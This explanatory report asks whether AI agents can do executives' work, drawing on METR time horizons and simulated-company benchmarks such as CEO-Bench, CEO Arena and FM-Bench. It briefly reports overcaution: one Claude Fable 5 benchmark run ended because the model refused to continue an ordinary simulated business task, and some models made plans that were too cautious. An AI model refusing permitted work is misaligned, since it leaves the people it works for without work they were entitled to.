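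Between January 2023 and May 2025, models' success rate on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the cleaner and the messier half of the tasks. At that rate, models gained 8 points in about six months, so one more kind of mess would delay automation by about that long rather than prevent it. This is the best evidence against the idea that models improve only at tidy work. However, the tasks were clean overall, so the messier half was messy only by comparison, and nobody knows whether this calculation holds for tasks with a messiness score of 14.

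The effect of messiness may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers chose factors they expected to cause problems for the models of the time, so newer models may be less affected by them. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and there were very few short, messy ones to compare them with.

Models do not always struggle where office workers do, and making a task messier can even make it easier for a model. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's title from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original question mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the title, it searched more widely. This result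 comes from a single task.

### When no program can score the work

The lack of an automatic way to check answers may matter more than any other kind of mess. Nearly all of METR's original tasks had a program that checked whether the answer was right, which few jobs have. METR reports that agents' scores fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead. For example, code can pass a test of whether it runs even if no colleague could maintain it.

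The November update included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. OpenAI has also found that models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

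The gap probably comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of attempts, but badly for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. METR's January note adds that developers can train on anything a program can score, so tests scored this way tend to overstate what models can do. This is a reason to expect strategy and management to lag behind software for some time, even though models keep improving at all three.

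### Do longer tasks fail more often?

METR's method depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Two other studies suggest this is much less true outside software.

Mertens and colleagues, whose MIT study had workers grade short written answers, measured how success changed with the time a task takes a person. They worked in log-odds, the logarithm of the number of successes per failure. For each tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27. When they fitted the same equation to METR's data, the fall was 1.08. Suppose a model succeeds at 60 per cent of one-hour tasks, which is a log-odds of about 0.41. The two slopes then give:

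| Time the task takes a person | With the MIT slope | With the METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

How steeply success falls with task length affects how suddenly automation arrives. If the slope is steep, improving models can quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, which would give workers who do those tasks little warning. With the shallow MIT slope, success rises gradually at every length, so workers would see the change coming, but doing longer tasks would give them little protection.

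On the Remote Labor Index, which is made from real freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success stayed level or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. The agents could not do some quick work, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. Even in software, success does not always fall as jobs get longer. METR's note mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's success, although expensive jobs should take longer. The note's author did not know why.

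Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap between their slope and METR's. METR's data include tasks of a few seconds that almost every model gets right, which could make the curve steeper, but leaving out the shortest tasks changed the METR slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. The MIT raters estimated task times, whereas METR mostly timed people, and poor estimates flatten a slope. But the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Combining 41 models did not cause the flat slope, because nearly all of them had fairly flat curves individually.

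They thought it more likely that the tasks themselves were different. In their model, a task contains a number of critical steps, and a fatal mistake at any of them ruins the result. The number of critical steps grows with the task's length T according to

N = N₀ × T^γ

A task that is ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps if γ is 1, but only 1.8 times as many if γ is 0.25. The METR slope is four times the MIT slope, so if the two sets of tasks are otherwise alike, γ is four times as large for METR's. This is plausible, because when a programmer tracks down a fault, each test depends on what the last one showed, and a wrong assumption early on can waste the rest of the day. In a plan for a staff training programme, the budget can still be right even if the paragraph about evaluation is weak.

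Another possible explanation is the way people graded the MIT answers. Even when a task would take a person a week, the answer could be at most 700 words, and the rater read it without carrying it out, whereas METR used programs that ran the code. If long work contains more hidden flaws, raters would have missed many of them, and success would seem to fall less than it really did. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should, if anything, have made long tasks look worse, and that 84 per cent of answers were shorter than 600 words. But neither point addresses hidden flaws, because a short plan can read well and still be impossible to carry out.

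Hidden flaws can't explain the freelance results, since judges compared the finished work with a professional's. The mix of projects is a more likely explanation. If every agent fails at a quick music transcription but at least one completes a long data project, success rates can stay flat overall as projects get longer, even if longer projects are harder within each field. The best agent completed only 38 projects, too few to test this within each field.

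The MIT results also differ between occupations. The slope was −0.28 for management tasks and −0.14 for office support, so making a task ten times longer would lower a 60 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent in management and 57 per cent in office support. That difference is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that long tasks are a special obstacle in management. In about half of the 22 fields, including law and most health work, length had no statistically significant effect.

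The number of hours a task takes seems to be a poor measure of how hard it is for an agent. Length matters when each step depends on the one before and mistakes don't show until the end. Much of an executive's work is like that, but so are some tasks that take an afternoon.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

A recent software project shows how much an agent can do on a long task when its mistakes are easy to see. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude moved about 535,000 lines of it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

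This was possible because the old program already showed what the new one had to do. An engineer can find mistakes by giving both versions the same input and comparing the results, and the agent can then try again, which takes some computing time. Without such corrections, one fatal error in every 10,000 lines would have left more than 50 in the new version, and by the simple compounding calculation, the chance of having none would have been practically zero.

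The rewrite would also score low on most of METR's messiness factors. The old code does not change unless its developers change it, no competitor exploits a bad first attempt, and nobody has to ask customers what they want. Much of the translation can also be split into separate files, so it is probably shorter in METR's sense than the number of lines suggests. Someone still had to decide that Bun should move to Rust, and comparing the two versions cannot show whether that decision was right.

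Some office work is like this. An insurer that moves 200,000 old policies to a new system can compare the premiums before and after, and a bank can check that two sets of accounts agree. Such projects take teams months, but agents might be able to do them before they can handle a ten-minute phone call with a grieving claimant.

### Right once and right every time

An employer who hands over a task also needs the agent to keep getting it right. Suppose a shop gets 100 kinds of complaint equally often, and a model answers 97 per cent of complaints well. If the model always fails on the same three kinds, the shop can send those to a clerk and trust the model with the rest. But if the model has a 3 per cent chance of failing on each complaint, it will get ten complaints of the same kind right only about 74 per cent of the time, and the shop cannot safely leave any kind unchecked.

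Real models probably fall in between, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. So a shop that likes all of a model's replies to 50 typical complaints may still get a bad reply when a customer words one of those complaints differently.

Inconsistency matters more on long tasks. According to METR's note, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, especially where failure does serious harm and the result is hard to check. No existing test can show that an agent reaches this level on long tasks. To measure a 99 per cent horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the work left for people. An agent that needs help half as often will probably have more complicated problems when it does, and these will take a person longer to fix.

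Horizons of months or years are also hard to interpret, according to the note, because people who work on something for that long usually work with others, and METR had no tasks in which an agent deals with a person over many exchanges. If a model reached a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it matched an employee whose manager gives regular feedback or one who works entirely alone. To find out, researchers need a setting in which an agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, and some have built one by simulating a company for 500 days.

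## Simulated companies run by language models

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University, puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. (A separate test of resource reallocation has the same name.) NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

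The agent uses 34 tools and a database of 19 tables to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large customers and so on. Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum quality that the agent cannot see, and these limits drift over time.

NovaMind has several features that METR counts as messy: money is limited, the market changes and it is hard to tell what caused a result. But the goal is clear and most of the information comes in neat tables, so vague instructions and free-form text are unlikely to be the reason if an agent does badly.

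### One week at NovaMind

Each week starts with a blank conversation. The harness deletes the record of what the agent did before and keeps only its instructions and a memory file that the agent writes for itself. A typical week might go like this:

1. The agent reads its notes and searches the database for cash, new subscribers, cancellations and support tickets.
2. It finds that cancellations have doubled in one customer group. The price may be too high, the servers may be overloaded or a competitor may have improved its product. The agent looks for clues in complaints and news on a simulated social network.
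3. It decides what to change. It could improve the product for that group alone, move the group's advertising to another channel or give a discount to customers who seem likely to leave.
4. It makes offers to large customers, who may take days to reply.
5. It forecasts the company's cash four weeks ahead, updates its notes and ends the week.

The simulator then runs the next seven days. Each day it draws a random number of possible customers, and the average depends on advertising, reputation, the season and the economy. A person subscribes if the product seems good enough for the price. Existing customers make the same judgement when their monthly bill arrives, then stay, switch plans or cancel. Fixed rules decide almost all of this, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business in which a language model plays the supplier and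 may reward an agent's unrealistic promises.

NovaMind has to spend money before it earns it back. If it spends $60 on advertising to win a customer who pays $25 a month, it recovers the money only with the third payment, and never does if the customer leaves after two. A competitor can cause customers to leave early by raising the quality they expect, partly in response to what the agent does. If the agent has improved the product by 10 points for everyone, the competitor's next move can raise expectations by 2 to 5 points. Improvements for a single customer group are harder to copy.

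### How much money the agents made

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and compared the best runs. In the July 2026 results, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million. A simple baseline that follows fixed rules and uses no language model made $15.8 million.

This ranking is recent. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* describes earlier results, in which three models beat the baseline:

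| | Earlier results | July results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, best run | $47.2 million | $12.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8, best run | $27.8 million | More than $1 million, less than Fable 5 |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |

The earlier Fable 5 figure was already doubtful. According to The Decoder, one of the model's three runs ended because it refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. Even so, the best models went from clearly beating a simple policy to clearly losing to it within weeks, so neither result firmly supports a claim about executives.

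The best runs also hide how often companies failed. An early set of results, for ten models, gives the number of bankruptcies:

| Model | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | $27.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | $390,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | $98,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $21.3 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | $70,000 |
| GLM 5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 | 3 each | None |

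Twenty of the 30 companies went bankrupt. None of Grok 4.20's companies lasted longer than 37 days. GPT-5.5 had one excellent run and two bankruptcies. If the bankruptcies count as zero, it averaged about $7.1 million, less than half of what the baseline made. The average matters because the owners of a real company cannot run it three times and keep the best result. In the July results, too, even the strongest models did not consistently make a profit.

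The price of the model hardly matters here. Opus 4.8's best run cost $213 in fees to manage a company for 16 months, while bad decisions could have lost $1 million.

Chen and colleagues estimate that NovaMind could end with as much as $2.2 billion, far more than any result so far. They assumed that all 26 groups sign up quickly at the highest price they would accept, then cut the total by about half to allow for delays and other problems. Nobody has found a strategy that earns that much, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well a good manager would do.

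The July results predate GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average, compared with about $5,700 for Fable 5.

### What went wrong, and what stronger models did

Claude Opus 4.7 cut back too early. When something went wrong, it reduced spending to preserve cash, and it kept doing so. So it never went bankrupt in the early results, but it never made a profit either. NovaMind's competitors keep improving, so the company gradually loses customers if it stops investing.

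Opus 4.8 explored more widely at first and won many customers. It became passive once it had a comfortable amount of cash, and about halfway through the run it had no customers left. Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept them throughout, and it was still changing its strategy late in the run. The scoring rule favors Opus 4.8 because it counts only cash on day 500, and a real software company with no customers would be worth little more than its cash.

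Most models also failed to use information they had. NovaMind can advertise through five channels, which work differently for each customer group, and the database contains enough history to compare them. Yet most models spent less than 20 per cent of a group's advertising money on the best channel, which is the share an agent would spend on it by choosing at random.

In the early results, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were better at this. They also forecast their cash more accurately and noticed a competitor's first improvement sooner than most other models. On day 77 of one run, with $1.27 million in the bank, Opus 4.8 wrote its own simulation of the company. It projected that after 26 weeks NovaMind would be $8.4 million in debt in the worst case, have $9.0 million in the middle case and have $30.0 million in the best case. GPT-5.5 searched records of past negotiations to work out what large customers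 would accept. Both models spent almost 90 per cent of their development money on improvements for particular groups, compared with 10 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and an average of 43 per cent for the rest.

Some of these comparisons rest on crude measures. Chen and colleagues measured planning by how often a model wrote "if" in its notes, and awareness of competition by how soon it wrote "competitor". A model that often writes "if" may still plan badly. The finding about targeted development is more convincing, because the simulator makes targeted improvements harder to copy. The baseline's results also support it, since the baseline succeeds while spending nearly all its development money on one group.

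### Changing the competitor, the length and the harness

Chen and colleagues found that the agents did better against a weaker competitor and much better with none. They conclude that the changing market is a crucial part of the challenge. That is probably true, but a weaker competitor would help any manager by making customers easier to keep. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish trouble adapting to change from the greater difficulty of making money in a competitive market.

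They also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to finish with as much cash as possible. No model they tested finished with more cash than it started with, so the length of the job is not the only obstacle. The Decoder reports that only GPT-5.5 had finished with more than its starting cash in the earlier results.

Fifty days gives investments little time to pay off, though. A customer who joins on day 20 pays only once or twice before the end, and even Fable 5's best 500-day run was down to $626,000 on day 30. But the agents knew when the simulation would end, so a manager who understood the delays would have spent very little and could probably have kept most of the million.

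The harness, the software around the model, also affected the results. Most results come from a minimal harness that Chen and colleagues built, which gives the agent a computer terminal and a memory file. When they ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two commercial programming harnesses, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and made less money than in the minimal one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the programming instructions in these products caused the difference. A model's score therefore depends partly on its harness, and a better harness might raise it.

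### Eight companies in one market

*CEO ARENA* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) has agents compete with each other, whereas NovaMind's competitor is a set of rules. Eight companies each start with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 of inventory, and sell similar products to the same customers for 500 days. Every week the agents set prices, order inventory, buy advertising, invest in research and capacity, and bid for large orders. Each agent sees its own company's records and public prices, but not its rivals' accounts.

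Yan and colleagues tested eight models and a rule-based baseline. Each market had room for only eight companies, so they used nine line-ups, each leaving out a different contestant. They ran each line-up in three versions of the market, producing 27 markets and 216 company results, 24 for each contestant. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what it started with.

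| Who ran the company | Average gain or loss | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,900 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,400 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 |
| Rule-based baseline | −$47,300 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,800 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,300 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,400 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,900 | 9 |

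Three of the eight models beat the baseline. Two thirds of the 216 companies lost money, but only 16 went bankrupt. Astra's average gain was about 23 per cent of its company's starting value. Anthropic's entry, Sonnet 5, is smaller than Fable 5, which led CEO-Bench, so the table is not a ranking of AI companies.

Each average includes all 24 results, which makes it more trustworthy than a best run out of three. But the results cover only three versions of the market, and luck affects them. When Yan and colleagues repeated one version twice, Astra and Sol made a profit on average every time, although Sol's average ranged from $17,000 to $87,000. Qwen lost $20,400 on average in the original runs, gained $26,100 in one repeat and lost $51,600 in the other, where it did slightly worse than the baseline. Its third place, ahead of the baseline, is therefore much less certain than the success of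 the two OpenAI models.

The three successful models ran their companies differently. Astra repeatedly cut back stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and shrank the company when demand weakened. Qwen wrote down in advance when it would reverse a change in price or budget. Yan and colleagues suggest that all three did well because they kept their spending in line with demand. Opus 4.7 failed to do this at NovaMind when it kept cutting.

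A company can also gain at its rivals' expense. Yan and colleagues measured this by comparing markets where a model ran one company with markets where the baseline ran that company. With Sol in charge, the company did about $132,000 better than with the baseline, but the eight companies together did $90,000 worse. With Astra in charge, the eight companies together did $467,000 better. Sol seems to have taken more customers from its rivals, while Astra's rivals saved money by spending less. The total for Sol fell in only two of the three versions of the market, so this difference between the models is tentative.

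### What it means to lose to a fixed policy

CEO-Bench found that no model could beat a few lines of rules. How much this counts against the models depends on where the rules came from.

The CEO-Bench baseline sells to one of the 26 customer groups and keeps its three prices fixed at $12, $25 and $55. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $200 a day improving it for everyone. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. Support spending grows with the number of subscribers, and server capacity follows usage. If cash falls to $100,000, the baseline stops all optional spending. It does no market research, does not negotiate with large customers and ignores the social network.

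Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of this policy and reported the best. They tested them in the same simulated market that the agents faced, with the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events), so choosing the best version afterwards gave the policy some benefit of hindsight that the agents lacked. The policy also looked up the best advertising channel in a table that the agents could not see.

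Yan and colleagues chose the baseline for CEO Arena more fairly, by searching for a good policy in 75 separate simulated markets and then using it in the final test. The policy lost money on average, and three models did better. The search markets had nine companies and the final test had eight, so the policy may not be the best one for the final test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost to the baseline in CEO-Bench, beat this one by about $146,000.

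A third simulation, *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), included both a policy with inside information and policies without it. An agent runs a fictional football club for 20 seasons. It buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, picks teams and invests in facilities, and the board can dismiss it. The agent cannot see players' true ability, and scouts give it biased estimates.

| Simulation | What the fixed policy knew | Result |
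|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | The best of 24 settings in the agents' own market, and the best advertising channels | Beat all 16 models |
| CEO Arena | The best settings in 75 other markets | Beat five of eight models |
| FM-Bench | Nothing hidden | Failed in 7 of 9 runs, while all 15 models completed every run |
| FM-Bench | Every player's true ability | Beat all 15 models on average score |

Policies that knew more about their particular world did better against the models, though the comparison is rough because the simulations differ in many other ways. The scripts' seven failures in FM-Bench are also less impressive than they look, because one script acted at random and another did nothing. But the script with sensible management rules also failed at least once.

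Most agents in CEO-Bench ended up with less money than a baseline that follows a few rules, although they had far more information than it used and did far more with it. They missed a good strategy that was not complicated. The baseline picks one kind of customer, keeps improving the product for them and keeps advertising. This takes a real risk early on, because at about $7,000 a day the baseline would use up its $1 million in less than five months if nobody subscribed. An able founder might well have chosen something similar. The result does not mean that a few rules are enough to manage a firm, because someone has to find the right rules first, and an agent gets only one attempt.

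### How people do in a simulation

Nobody has published a human score for CEO-Bench, so we don't know whether an experienced founder would make much more than Fable 5's $12.6 million or go bankrupt. This is a serious gap in the argument that models cannot do an executive's job. Many real start-ups fail, and if most people would also fail the test, it could not show that models are worse than executives.

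Wang and colleagues had six first-time players each run a football club under the same conditions as the models. Four failed, and the best finished at the bottom of the models' ranking. With so few players, all new to the game, we can't tell how an experienced manager would do, but the result does suggest that running a simulated organisation for years is hard for people too.

Fable 5 scored highest among the models, averaging 90.9, compared with 95.5 for the script that could see players' true ability. The score grows with the logarithm of a club's success, so the gap is larger than it looks. If the whole difference came from the club's growth in value, the script's club would have grown roughly 60 per cent more than Fable 5's.

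The models also shared a weakness in negotiation. Each rejected bid for a player raises the selling club's hidden asking price, so a series of low offers makes the player more expensive. The typical model made 30 offers for each player it signed, and none inferred the hidden prices from hundreds of rejections. A real sporting director would probably phone the selling club and ask for its price. Using more computation did not help. Higher-scoring models kept their money invested, opened contract renewals early and stopped making investments with slow returns near the end of the simulation.

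### The parts of the job that are missing

The simulated jobs are harder than an executive's in some respects. Unlike an executive, the agent at NovaMind has no finance department to share the analysis, cannot visit a customer, and forgets everything it did not write down. The football managers studied by Wang and colleagues also depended on their own notes. The study found that some models let their notebooks grow without limit and others rewrote their plans every season.

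But the simulations leave out much of what executives spend their time on. CEO-Bench has no fundraising, security or legal compliance, and CEO Arena has no financing, labour market or regulation. NovaMind's product is represented only by a quality score. To explain what steering a company involves, the Princeton researchers use the example of Steve Jobs, who cut Apple's range to four kinds of computer in 1997, when the company was 90 days from bankruptcy, The Decoder reports. An agent at NovaMind can choose which customers to serve, but it cannot come up with a new product. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, however, models start real businesses and choose what to sell.

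CEO-Bench and CEO Arena have no staff for the agent to lead. When the agent raises the development budget, the product improves according to a formula, and nobody resigns, hides a delay or argues that another department should have had the money. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a start-up for a year, comes closer because the agent has to manage employees and a growing payroll. FM-Bench has a board, but the board judges only results and finances, so its trust in the agent doesn't depend on whether the agent explains a bad season or conceals it.

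Garicano's case for human executives depends mostly on these missing parts, especially authority over staff. A model could make $100 million at NovaMind while only having to persuade customers to accept the subscription price. The simulations therefore test one part of the executive's job: allocating money under uncertainty and dealing with the consequences. The best models can already keep a simulated company in business for 500 days and sometimes make it grow, but not yet reliably enough for an owner with only one company to depend on them.

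## Strategic judgement compared with that of people

An agent running a simulated company can fail because it makes bad decisions, or because it loses track of good ones over hundreds of days. Researchers test the decisions alone by giving a model a single problem or a short game, along with all the relevant facts. These shorter tests also make it easier to include people, since a student or a manager can play a two-hour game but is unlikely to run a simulated company for 500 days.

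### Moving money between business units

One of a chief executive's main tasks is to decide which parts of the company get money. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) turns this task into a test called CEO-Bench, which is unrelated to Princeton's test of the same name. The model reads about a company with three to five business units, including its cash, debts and past decisions, and gets conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. It must then say how much capital to take from which units, where to put it and why.

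A program uses fixed rules to score each plan out of 100. It checks whether the plan deals with the advisers' warnings, moves a suitable amount of money, takes earlier decisions into account and obeys hard limits, such as a minimum for each unit. Most scenarios allow more than one strategy.

In one scenario, a company has a fast-growing platform business but only 8.2 months of cash. The head of marketing wants to move 20 to 25 per cent of the capital. The head of finance warns that a large shift could lead the lenders to review their terms, and the head of technology says the platform can't absorb more than 6 percentage points until its infrastructure improves. In another, a company has spent years building up a promising unit when a shock shrinks that unit's market by 35 per cent.

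| Model | Capital moved, growing platform | Score | Capital moved, after the shock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Gemma 4 27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the head of marketing in the platform scenario, then barely retreated after the shock. The most common fault, however, was leaving the existing allocation mostly unchanged. Of 65 plans, 60 obeyed all the hard limits, but the program marked 21 as not bold enough. Dai and colleagues suspect that models trained to follow instructions are cautious in general.

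The scoring explains some of this. The program deducts more for moving too little when a company needs a transformation than for moving too much when it should be careful. Nemotron's shift of 6 per cent stayed within the technology head's limit but earned only 61 points. Dai and colleagues defend their preference for boldness by citing McKinsey's research on 1,600 firms, which found that those that moved the most capital between units created more value. But firms that are doing well may also find it easier to move capital. Qwen and Nemotron also moved plenty after the shock, so their caution seems to depend on how clear the case for change is.

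Nobody has given the test to people, so we don't know whether an experienced executive would have been bolder. Dai and colleagues invented all the companies, used small or old models, and ran each model only once on each of the 13 scenarios. Their ranking is also uncertain. Gemma leads the main results with 73.9 points, but averaging their scores for individual scenarios puts GPT-OSS first with 74.3 and Gemma second with 73.5.

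### GPT-4o as a car company's chief executive

The best-known contest between a model and human managers took place in 2024, and its results are now out of date. Researchers at Cambridge's business school had 344 people play a game based on the American car industry, with real data on sales, prices and events such as Covid-19. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, the players were students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. Each player made strategic decisions for a car company year by year, trying to raise its market value and avoid being fired by a virtual board. The researchers then compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best managers.

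GPT-4o led on almost every measure. It designed appealing cars at low cost, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that it also beat the students on market share and profitability. But the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. After early successes, the model had pursued growth and profit as hard as it could, which left the company badly placed when the game's pandemic cut demand. According to Entrepreneur, Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, said the model was not very good at handling abrupt changes. The best students had grown their companies more slowly and kept more room to adapt.

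The researchers concluded that AI could not take over a chief executive's full responsibility. Their results support this only weakly, because the managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board dismissed both sooner than the students. If early dismissal shows that the model is unfit for the job, the same must be true of the managers, who were the only players who managed people for a living. The comparison covers one model and four people, and Mudassir founded the company that designed the game.

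### Thirty-four models and 249 students

A larger study, Allen and McDonald's *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), gives a better comparison. It used Back Bay Battery, a simulation with a long history in business school teaching. The player runs a battery maker for eight years. At first, an established battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue, and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a research budget of up to 3 per cent of forecast revenue.

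Around the fourth year of the simulation, foreign competitors push down the price of the established battery. The supercapacitor could replace the lost sales, but only after several years of investment without a return. Players who ignore the supercapacitor make good profits from a shrinking business. Those who switch too early run out of money and are fired after three years of losses or a very bad sales forecast.

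Models might have read about the game Back Bay Battery in training, so Allen and McDonald renamed everything in it. The company became EnergyCo, and the supercapacitor became a "Quantum Storage Cell". When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four described the game in detail, but none gave useful advice about EnergyCo.

The researchers scored each run by averaging three measures: total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the last year. They scaled each measure from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. They compared the scores of 34 models with those of 249 MBA students at a leading American university, using each student's first attempt.

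| Compared with the average student | Models |
|---|---|
| Better | o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o |
| Worse | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 |

Models improved until early 2025 and then got worse, even as their scores in science kept rising. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made good profits but spent little on the supercapacitor. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on it because of "long lead times". Dai and colleagues found the same preference for the existing business in smaller models.

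The students had an advantage, though, because they were taking a course on how new technologies displace established ones and could guess what the game was about. Neither they nor the models were told whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth, and profit counts for only one third of the score. A player with the highest profit and the lowest results on the other two measures would get 0.33. GPT-5 may have treated profit as the goal, as many owners would.

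To test whether the models had misunderstood the goal, Allen and McDonald told them to focus on the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, but still worse than o3-mini did without the hint, so a misunderstanding explains only part of their weakness. The hint made o3-mini much worse, because it neglected the established battery and lost its job early. A firm relying on one of these models would therefore have to word its instructions carefully, and it would need to know the right strategy already to choose the right wording.

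The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so current ones might perform differently. The study also found that a newer model can be worse than an older one at this kind of decision. GPT-4o beat the average student here, a year after the Cambridge board had fired it, which is a reason not to judge any model's strategic ability from one game.

### Forecasting

Executives constantly have to make predictions, such as whether a supplier will survive the winter or a rival will cut its prices. Researchers can measure this part of their judgement best, because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong.

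Measured by forecasting, models' strategic judgement is now about as good as that of the best people. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the contest before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals scored 0.26 points more per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

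A forecast is only one ingredient of a decision. Suppose the shop that sells kettles fears that its manufacturer will fail before Christmas. Losing the stock would cost it $100,000, and signing up a second manufacturer costs $20,000. The precaution is worth paying for if

p × L > c

where p is the probability of failure, L is the loss that the precaution prevents and c is its cost. With these invented figures, the shop should act if the probability is above 20 per cent. A forecaster who says 30 per cent and one who says 45 per cent lead it to the same choice, so better forecasting helps only when it moves the estimate across that line.

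Someone at the shop also had to think of the question. In a contest, the organisers write the questions and give each one a date and a rule for settling it, while the owner may never wonder about the manufacturer. The owner also has to come up with the options, such as buying stock early or lending the manufacturer money. Acting can then change the odds, because a manufacturer that hears about the second contract may put the shop last in its queue. If the manufacturer survives, the owner can't be sure whether the $20,000 was wasted or was sensible insurance.

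Forecasters answer many questions, so luck largely evens out and good forecasters become easy to recognise. A chief executive may make only a few very large decisions in a career. This makes it hard to show that a model has better judgement than an executive, and equally hard to show that the executive has good judgement.

### Can models go beyond common knowledge?

Allen and McDonald's study appeared in Strategy Science's *Special Issue on Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), which also contains a dispute about whether language models could ever be good strategists. McBride's *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) makes the clearest case against them.

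McBride starts from how the models work. A model learns the most frequent patterns of words best. When it writes, the software picks mostly from the likeliest continuations, so rare ideas seldom come out. The result is a machine that is superb at expressing the centre of what people have already written. McBride sorts strategic work by how far it lies from that centre:

| Difficulty for a model, according to McBride | Examples |
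|---|---|
| Easy | Summarising sources, combining feedback, applying a standard framework to a firm |
| Moderate | Drawing analogies, combining familiar ideas, routine calculations |
| Hard | Explaining a puzzling change, reasoning about cause and effect, devising a new kind of strategy |
| Hardest | Deciding under deep uncertainty, long-range planning, ideas that contradict several accepted beliefs |

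The last row matters most to a company, because a strategy that every competitor could get from the same model gives no lasting advantage. McBride's example is the first iPhone. In 2006 the phone industry believed that a good phone needed a physical keyboard, a removable battery, a plastic screen, a slimmed-down operating system and the fastest network. Apple rejected all five beliefs. McBride argues that a model trained on everything written by then would have proposed a better BlackBerry.

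Some of the supporting evidence is old. McBride relies heavily on experiments from 2023. The models tested could decode a message whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, a common puzzle online, but not one shifted by two. This showed that their performance depended heavily on how common a task was. Developers have since trained models on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a correct solution however rare it is.

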